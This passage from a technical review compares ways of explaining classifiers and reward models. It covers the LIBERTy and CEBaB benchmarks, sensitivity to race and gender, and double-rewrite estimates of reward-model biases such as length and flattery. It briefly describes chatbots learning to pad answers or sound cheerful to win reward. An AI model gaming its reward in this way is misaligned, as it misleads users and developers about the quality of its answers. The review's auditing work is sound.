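Toker and colleagues explain five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on texts from each dataset, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. To test rewriting, they had another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edit the original text. The matching methods search a separate set of 500 texts and average the three best matches. To find matches, one method uses predictions of all the concepts, another uses a general-purpose sentence encoder, and the third uses a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the dataset's label.

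The table gives the error distance for each explained model, averaged over the datasets, followed by the two overall scores. Lower error and higher order-faithfulness are better.

| Method | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Overall error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
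| Matching, general encoder | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The order is reversed on CEBaB, where matching does better than rewriting. The fine-tuned encoder does best overall, but its lead depends heavily on which model is being explained. It does by far the best on DeBERTa, which is the same kind of network trained for the same task, so matching with this encoder comes close to using DeBERTa itself. On Llama-3.1, its error is only 0.01 below that of the general encoder. For GPT-4o's judgements of CVs, rewriting has the lowest error, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the fine-tuned encoder. Anyone auditing a commercial language model therefore has less reason to prefer the fine-tuned encoder than the overall result suggests.

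Rewriting scores 0.10 for order-faithfulness when Llama-3.1 diagnoses diseases, far below random guessing. Ties may explain the low score. If two rewrites leave the model's output unchanged, the predicted effects differ by zero, which matches neither a positive nor a negative sign.

Order-faithfulness is higher when the methods only have to rank the concepts over a whole dataset, because some errors cancel across texts. The fine-tuned encoder then averages 0.84, compared with 0.82 for matching on predicted concepts and 0.62 for rewriting. ConceptSHAP, a method that divides the credit for a model's predictions among concept vectors found by TCAV, averages 0.41 on the three trained models. Rewriting can again do well on GPT-4o. For the nurses' interviews, it puts 20 of the 21 pairs of concepts in the right order, as many as the fine-tuned encoder.

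### How strongly the models respond to race and gender

LIBERTy's pairs also show directly how much each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all the class scores and average the sum over texts. They calculate the same quantity for the true label by running the equations many times.

| Dataset and concept | True label | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
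| CVs: race | 0.636 | 0.522 | 0.417 |
| CVs: gender | 0.369 | 0.361 | 0.208 |
| CVs: age | 0.913 | 0.503 | 0.355 |
| CVs: education | 1.357 | 0.799 | 0.679 |
| CVs: work experience | 0.866 | 0.756 | 0.727 |
| CVs: certificates | 0.599 | 0.425 | 0.227 |
| Violence: race | 0.484 | 0.691 | 0.724 |
| Violence: gender | 1.271 | 1.314 | 0.594 |
| Violence: age | 1.154 | 1.045 | 0.300 |
| Violence: department | 1.232 | 1.308 | 1.203 |

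Toker and colleagues conclude that Qwen-2.5 reproduces the true effects best among the trained models. Its values are clearly closer for workplace violence, where they are off by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa. But for CVs, DeBERTa is slightly closer, off by 0.18 on average compared with 0.22 for Qwen-2.5.

GPT-4o responds little to most demographic concepts. Toker and colleagues think this is probably due to post-training, when developers adjust a language model's behaviour, for instance to reduce discrimination. In support of this, GPT-4o responded weakly even though the instructions for judging CVs explicitly told it to take demographic information into account.

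However, a simpler explanation for GPT-4o's weak responses to race and gender in the CV data could be its weak response to education. In the equations, race and gender affect an applicant's quality only through education and what follows from it. The sensitivities are total effects, so a classifier that ignored race but valued education would still appear sensitive to race. GPT-4o's response to education is half the true effect, and its responses to race and gender are 66% and 56% of the true effects. These weak responses to race and gender could therefore arise without any special treatment of either. Changing race in the CVs while holding education and the other concepts fixed would measure the direct effect of race and help to show which explanation is right.

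GPT-4o is an exception in the nurses' interviews, where its sensitivity to race is 0.724, higher than the true effect and higher than that of any other model. Llama-3.1 responds weakly to demographic concepts in these interviews, but it responds about as weakly to the other concepts, with values between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven. Its weak response to demographic concepts is therefore not evidence that its developers removed a bias.

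### Does the reference favour a method?

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB makes rewriting look more accurate than it is. Crowdworkers and language models both make small edits to an existing text, so a benchmark made of human edits tests how well a model imitates human editing. In LIBERTy, a counterfactual has to follow the equations, which Gemini must infer. In the example above, nothing would lead Gemini to give the male applicant a master's degree.

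The results for the medical posts suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Five of the seven symptoms there affect no other symptom, so the correct counterfactual for each of those five changes only that symptom. This dataset should therefore be the easiest for Gemini, but rewriting has its highest error there, 0.67, compared with 0.52 for CVs and 0.47 for workplace violence.

How the reference texts are produced may matter more. Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark of tweets on topics such as climate change, in which GPT-4 edited each test tweet to suggest a writer of a different age, gender or job. With one counterfactual per tweet, rewriting by ChatGPT seems to have by far the lowest error here too, and its average error over all their settings is 0.39, compared with 0.59 for their trained encoder. Although a model wrote these references, they are edits of existing texts, as in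 CEBaB. In LIBERTy, GPT-4o writes both versions from scratch, and the texts available for matching come from the same model and the same kinds of templates. Each benchmark therefore favours the method whose counterfactuals are most like its references.

The prompt given to Gemini matters less. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CVs and used the one that names both the confounders and the concepts that may change as a result, which they describe as the best. In their table, a prompt that lists all the concepts does slightly better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57. The fine-tuned encoder averages 0.28 on the same three models, so Gemini's error would still have been higher with the better prompt.

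Matching with a fine-tuned encoder does best on LIBERTy, which is harder to explain. On CEBaB, an encoder trained to predict the star rating did no better than a random review when it chose a single match, probably because it picks reviews with the same number of stars as the original, which pushes the estimated effect towards zero. The same bias should appear on LIBERTy. Until someone explains the difference, an auditor can't assume that the method will work on other texts.

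LIBERTy's references are exact in that they follow from the stated process, but that process includes GPT-4o, which changes more than the concepts. In one published example, the only listed concept that changes is an applicant's socioeconomic status, which rises from low to medium. The new statement also mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement, which the original does not. A human editor would regard these additions as mistakes, but under LIBERTy's definition, any effect they have on a classifier counts as an effect of socioeconomic status.

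No explanation method can predict such changes of wording, so part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. One could estimate how much by making a trivial change to GPT-4o's instructions, such as reordering the list of concepts, and measuring how much the classifier's scores change. CEBaB's edits are also noisy, since two crowdworkers may make the service in the same review sound better in different ways, but the rest of the review usually stays closer to the original than it does with GPT-4o.

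Another weakness is that some texts don't reveal all their listed concepts. Toker and colleagues asked 13 people to look for the concepts in a sample of texts. The readers could find or infer 100% of the values in the medical posts and 97.9% in the interviews, but only 84.7% in the CVs. If a CV never reveals the applicant's race, changing race in the equations can affect the classifier only through other concepts or accidental changes of wording. The readers still rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 on average for how convincing they were as two versions of one text.

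The two benchmarks suit different questions. A company that wants to know how a classifier reacts when a customer rewrites one sentence should test its explanations on edits. If it wants to know how scores would change when changing a concept also changes what that concept causes, it needs a reference like LIBERTy's, which includes those effects, provided that the equations behind it are acceptable.

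No reply to LIBERTy or direct successor seems to have appeared by October 2026. The most informative next test would be to swap the language models, so that Gemini writes the dataset and GPT-4o does the rewriting, and then to repeat the test using models that follow the original wording more closely when they write the dataset. If rewriting did better than matching in any of these versions, LIBERTy's ranking would depend on which model wrote the texts.

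## Reward models, where imperfect rewrites are corrected

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, so an auditor can change a concept in the response and see how the number changes. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which people have picked the better one. A common training method, based on the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in reward into a probability:

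$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, R is the reward, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers y₁. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves it unchanged, and a lead of 2.0 for y₁ always corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

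Developers use reward models to train chatbots to write responses that earn high rewards, to choose the highest-reward response from several, and to compare chatbots. If people often preferred longer answers because they contained more information, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and a chatbot trained with it will then learn to pad its answers. Similarly, a reward model that favours a cheerful tone could lead a chatbot to sound cheerful about bad news.

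### Typos that vanish in the rewrite

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) measure how much a reward model depends on a concept such as length, sentiment or helpfulness. The simplest estimate, which they call naive, is ConExp with rewards in place of class scores, and it is just as vulnerable to confounding.

An auditor can instead ask a language model to change the concept in each response, as Gat and colleagues do, and compare the rewrite's reward with the original's. But the language model changes other things too. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, even when instructed to change nothing else. The difference in reward then includes the effect of those corrections, much as EncDec-CaCE includes the effect of blur in generated images.

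To make this error visible, Reber and colleagues use a concept that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They add typos to some of the words in reviews that start with one. One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrites it to start with "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and the reward rises from −7.6 to −5.6. This comparison alone would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the review's reward by 2.0 points.

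The remedy is to have GPT-4o rewrite the first rewrite. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again ("It was great to see some of my favorite stars") but has no typos. Its reward is −5.6, the same as the first rewrite's, and the estimated effect is 0. The table also shows a review that starts with a consonant and has no added typos.

| Review | Starts with a vowel | Original | Rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
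|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great…" | Yes | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| "My girlfriend…" | No | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Averaged over these two reviews, the effect is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two. The naive estimate is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.

The second review also shows that the method does not depend on typos. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", which altered the story as well as the first letter. The second rewrite says "My ex-girlfriend", which keeps the altered story, so any effect the story has on the reward cancels when the two rewrites are compared.

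### The three estimates

Write Re(y, c) for a rewrite of response y in which the concept has the value c, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Of the n responses in the dataset, n₁ have the concept and n₀ lack it. Reber and colleagues estimate the effect separately for the two groups:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\big[R(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0))\big]$$

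$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,c_i=0}\big[R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0))\big]$$

ATT is the average treatment effect on the treated, which here means the responses that already have the concept, and ATU is the effect on the untreated. In both formulas, the version with the concept comes first. The original response supplies only the starting point, and its own reward never enters the calculation. The estimate for all responses, the ATE, weights the two groups by size:

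$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATE}} = \frac{n_1}{n}\,\widehat{\mathrm{ATT}} + \frac{n_0}{n}\,\widehat{\mathrm{ATU}}$$

The ATE is the CaCE of the concept on the reward, and it is a direct effect.

The effect of length can differ greatly between short and long answers. Suppose lengthening short answers raises their reward by 1.0 on average, because they tend to leave the reader with questions, while shortening long answers lowers their reward by only 0.2. Then the ATU is 1.0 and the ATT is 0.2. If three quarters of the answers are long, the ATE is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4, which describes neither group. A developer who wants to know whether the chatbot's long answers get their rewards because of their length needs the ATT. The ATU measures how much reward the chatbot would gain by lengthening its short answers.

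Reber and colleagues compare this asymmetry with the way people weigh gains and losses differently, but the comparison is loose because a reward model scores each response on its own. For the same two texts, removing a concept therefore exactly reverses the effect of adding it. The ATT and the ATU differ only because responses with the concept also differ in other ways from those without it.

### Why the errors cancel

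Under two assumptions, Reber and colleagues prove that all three estimates are correct on average and approach the true values as the sample grows. They treat a response as determined by the concept C, features Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and features ξ that it may change (such as typos).

The first assumption is that the features ξ follow the same distribution after every rewrite, whether the rewriter adds or removes the concept. For example, GPT-4o may correct typos always or only sometimes, as long as it does so equally often in both cases.

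The second assumption concerns the reward model. The reward must be a sum of two parts,

$$R = R_{C,Z}(x, C, Z) + R_\xi(x, \xi)$$

so that a typo costs the same number of points whether or not the response has the concept. The concept may still interact with Z. Length can matter more for some topics than for others, for example, which is one way for the ATT and the ATU to differ.

For a response that has the concept, let ξ′ be the changeable features after the first rewrite and ξ″ those after the second. The expected difference in reward is

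$$R_{C,Z}(x,1,Z) - R_{C,Z}(x,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(x,\xi'')] - \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(x,\xi')]$$

By the first assumption, ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution, so the last two terms cancel, leaving only the effect of the concept. By the second assumption, this effect is the same for the original response with its typos. Averaging over the responses that have the concept gives the ATT. The same argument for responses without the concept gives the ATU, and the ATE follows from both. The proof also requires that rewards are bounded and that the responses are a random sample that includes some with the concept and some without it.

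The theorem allows the rewrites to be poor but requires their errors to be the same in both directions. The second rewrite adds random variation to each comparison. A larger sample averages this out, but it cannot remove the bias that comes from rewriting only once. Reber and colleagues present the two assumptions only as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can in principle give the right answer.

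### When they don't cancel

A rewriter breaks the first assumption if its unintended changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose a reward model ignores length but adds 0.5 for a bulleted list. The rewriter produces a list 60% of the time when asked to lengthen a response and 20% of the time when asked to shorten one. Each comparison is between a lengthened and a shortened text, so the estimated effect of length is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2, although the true effect is 0.

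Reber and colleagues suggest checking the rewriter by comparing the rewards of the originals with those of the second rewrites. If rewriting changed only the concept, the two distributions would match. They did not match when GPT-4o changed the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations. The check detects corrected typos, but it can miss the bulleted lists. A rewriter might add a list whenever it lengthens a text and remove the list whenever it shortens one. The second rewrite would then restore every text to its original form and the rewriter would pass the check, but the estimate would still attribute the effect of the lists to length.

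The first assumption also fails if changes accumulate. Suppose each rewrite makes the prose a little more formal, and the reward model adds 0.1 each time. The second rewrite then always gets 0.1 more than the first for formality, which is unrelated to the concept. The ATT comes out 0.1 too high because it subtracts the first rewrite's score from the second's, and the ATU comes out 0.1 too low because it does the reverse. The errors cancel in the ATE if the groups are equal in size. If 80% of the responses have the concept, the ATE is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 too high.

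The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model adds 1.0 for politeness in responses without typos and nothing for politeness in responses with them. If half the responses in the dataset contain typos, the true ATE of politeness is 0.5, but a rewriter that corrects every typo gives an estimate of 1.0. That estimate is wrong for the dataset as a whole but correct for responses without typos, so it may be more useful if the reward model will only score a chatbot that rarely makes them.

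Another problem is that double rewriting may underestimate the effect of a concept that is easier to remove than to restore. One response in HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers that people have rated, summarises a conversation about treatments for anxiety. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this helpful again, GPT-4o could not recover the lost information and asked the user for more details. The reward model ArmoRM gave the three texts rewards of 0.164, 0.047 and 0.040. Comparing the original with the unhelpful version gives an effect of 0.117, but comparing the two rewrites gives −0.007, because the second rewrite is not a helpful response. Reber and colleagues print a random selection of these texts, and for three of its seven helpful responses, the second rewrite earns a lower reward than the deliberately unhelpful version.

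Some concepts do not apply to every response. For example, one chatbot response neutrally asked whether someone wants to fold clothes to the same size. It has no sentiment to reverse, and after two rewrites the question was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read the rewrites to look for such cases, and use only datasets in which the concept applies consistently.

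### Tests with an expected answer

In the first test, Reber and colleagues take film reviews from IMDB and vary the share of misspelled words in those that start with a vowel. They score the reviews with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. Starting with a vowel should have almost no effect on the reward. As typos increase, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of this effect become more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stays near zero. They give no sample size for this test.

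The second test replaces the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to recognise positive sentiment, whose output should depend little on a review's length. Reber and colleagues assembled eleven sets of IMDB reviews. The share of positive reviews that are long rises from half in the first set to all in the last, while the share of negative reviews that are long falls. They report a sample size of 9,374, but the group sizes they list add up to about 9,148. As the correlation between length and sentiment strengthens, the naive estimate rises steeply. The single-rewrite estimate stays near zero but becomes steadily more negative, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly changes.

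The paper doesn't explain why the single-rewrite estimate drifts. One possibility is that GPT-4o makes the sentiment of a review clearer. Suppose that length has no effect on the classifier's score, but that any rewrite raises the score of a positive review by 0.05 and lowers that of a negative one by 0.05. A long positive review then scores 0.05 less than its shortened version, and a lengthened negative review scores 0.05 less than the short original. In both cases, length appears to have an effect of −0.05. For long negative and short positive reviews, the apparent effect is +0.05. These errors cancel when all four groups are equally common, but not when long reviews are mostly positive. With two rewrites, both texts have the clearer sentiment, so the shift cancels within each pair.

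Both tests suit the method because GPT-4o corrects typos when rewriting in either direction, as the first assumption requires, and because the expected effect is zero, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass. The third test partly addresses this by measuring the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM in 5,148 HelpSteer responses, while the correlation between helpfulness and complexity varies from none to complete. The exact effect is unknown, but it should be positive and not change with the mixture of responses. The naive estimate rises with the correlation, while both rewriting estimates stay nearly constant, with the double-rewrite estimate varying less. Nobody seems to have checked double rewriting against a known nonzero effect.

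### How much of the length bias is real

Reber and colleagues then measured three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark: FsfairX, ArmoRM and NCSOFT's Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B. They used IMDB, HelpSteer and ELI5, a collection of answers to questions on Reddit. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 IMDB reviews cost about $60. To compare reward models with different scales, they expressed each effect as Cohen's d, the difference in average reward divided by the rewards' standard deviation.

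The naive estimates are much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. NCSOFT designed its model to correct several suspected biases of FsfairX, including a preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimate, NCSOFT's model improves on FsfairX less than it appears to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

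Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, four long and four short, with ArmoRM's rewards for each answer and its two rewrites. The effects of length in the table are calculated from those rewards and show how the estimates differ.

| Estimate | Four long answers | Four short answers | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | – | – | 0.014 |
| One rewrite | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
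| Two rewrites | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Eight answers are too few to draw conclusions about ArmoRM, but they illustrate the mechanism. One of the short answers begins in lower case and repeats a word. When GPT-4o lengthened and tidied it, the reward rose from 0.117 to 0.155. Shortening the tidied version lowered the reward only to 0.147, so most of the gain came from the tidying.

There are two reasons to be careful with the conclusion about length. First, GPT-4o determines how much longer a response becomes. In one published example, it expanded an answer from about 70 words to about 120 without adding any information. If the long and short answers in the dataset differ by more than that, the double-rewrite estimate will be smaller than the naive one partly because it measures a smaller change. Reporting the effect per added word would remove this ambiguity. Second, a chatbot in training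 may learn to lengthen responses in ways that GPT-4o did not use.

Reward still correlates with length in newer models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations on RewardBench 2 of 0.369 for a reward model from AllenAI and 0.267 for one from Skywork. These figures are not adjusted for answer quality, so they could arise because better answers tend to be longer.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied double rewriting to five concepts: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It used 100 questions for each concept, four reward models trained on the same Skywork data, and three chatbots acting as judges. Three people also judged each pair of responses. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of cases, so some preference for length remains after the correction. This percentage counts every win equally, however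 small the difference in reward, so it is consistent with a small average effect.

Comparing the reward models with human judgements shows which of the models' preferences are faults. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists almost as much, and the models disagreed with the majority of people in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the pairs. Double rewriting shows what a reward model responds to, but an auditor needs another standard to judge whether the model should respond that way.

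### Other ways to handle an imperfect rewrite

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) also compare two rewrites, but they make both directly from the original, one with the concept and one without it. This prevents changes from accumulating from the first rewrite to the second. However, a rewriter told to make minimal edits may return a response unchanged, typos included, if the concept is already present or absent as requested. The comparison is then again between an original and a single rewrite. Wang et al. also use rewriters from three companies, which guards against tendencies specific to one company's models but not against those that all three share.

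They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. The effect of formatting a response as a list was 0.02 points on 512 varied prompts, but 2.30 points on 64 requests for how-to guides. An average over all prompts would have hidden the larger effect. They also had a language model propose new biases and test them, and found that the reward model gives higher scores to answers about politics when there are three spaces between words.

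In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that methods such as double rewriting can only test concepts that someone has listed in advance. They train a language model to suggest which behaviours led one response to receive a higher reward than another. They then add each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, using a single rewrite each time. The suggestion passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. This is a rough safeguard against rewrites that also tidy the text. If every rewrite gains 0.5 points from corrected typos, a behaviour with no effect will pass the first half of the test but fail the second, because removing it will also raise the reward. On FsfairX, 48% of the suggestions from their best explainer passed both halves, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

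Another option is a placebo. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) studies language models that answer questions from supplied documents. To measure the effect of having the correct answer in a document, the experiment masks the answer in one copy and a different passage in another, then subtracts one effect from the other. Both copies contain a mask, so the effect of seeing one cancels. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models used as judges, instead derives an upper limit on how far imperfect rewrites can distort its results. The limit rises with the size of the errors.

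### Training on rewritten pairs

Developers can also train a reward model on rewritten pairs, in which case off-target changes affect what the model learns. If every worsened response in the training data is also shorter, the model will learn that short responses are bad.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method developed at Google DeepMind. Crome tries to make reward models judge answers by features that make them good, such as accuracy and relevance, rather than by features that merely accompany good answers, such as length and formatting. For each question, a language model lists the features that make an answer good. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these features at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

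These rewrites may change length and style along with accuracy, so Crome adds a second kind of training pair, made by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. For example, an accurate and an inaccurate answer about exercise are equally useless to someone who asked about tax. Training the reward model to give both answers the same reward teaches it to ignore any remaining differences in length or style. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to list those differences in advance.

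Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raises average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% and accuracy on its safety questions by up to 13.2%. Whether the unrelated questions work as intended is less certain. A reward model could learn to give equal rewards when both answers are off topic but still reward length when they are on topic. Estimating the effect of length by double rewriting, both before and after training, would test this directly, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

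Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, focus on length. When a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B, they generate versions of A and B with the same meaning but different lengths. If the preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons, they attribute the original preference to length and train the reward model to prefer B to a version of A that is as short as B. In a second set of pairs, they keep the length fixed and make the content worse. They report that a chatbot trained with the resulting reward model writes more concisely.

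The diagnosis relies on single rewrites. Cutting response A to the length of response B may remove a useful detail, in which case the reward model's preference should change. A classifier checks that the meaning is unchanged, but it may miss a small loss. One could lengthen the shortened version again and compare it with B. If the reward model still doesn't prefer it, the rewrites removed something other than length.

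Bharadwaj and colleagues use double rewrites for measurement but single rewrites for training. To make the training pairs, they add padding, jargon or another unwanted feature to the answer that people had already rejected. Training on these pairs reduced the reward models' average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models' preference for lists had been close to people's before the training reduced it.
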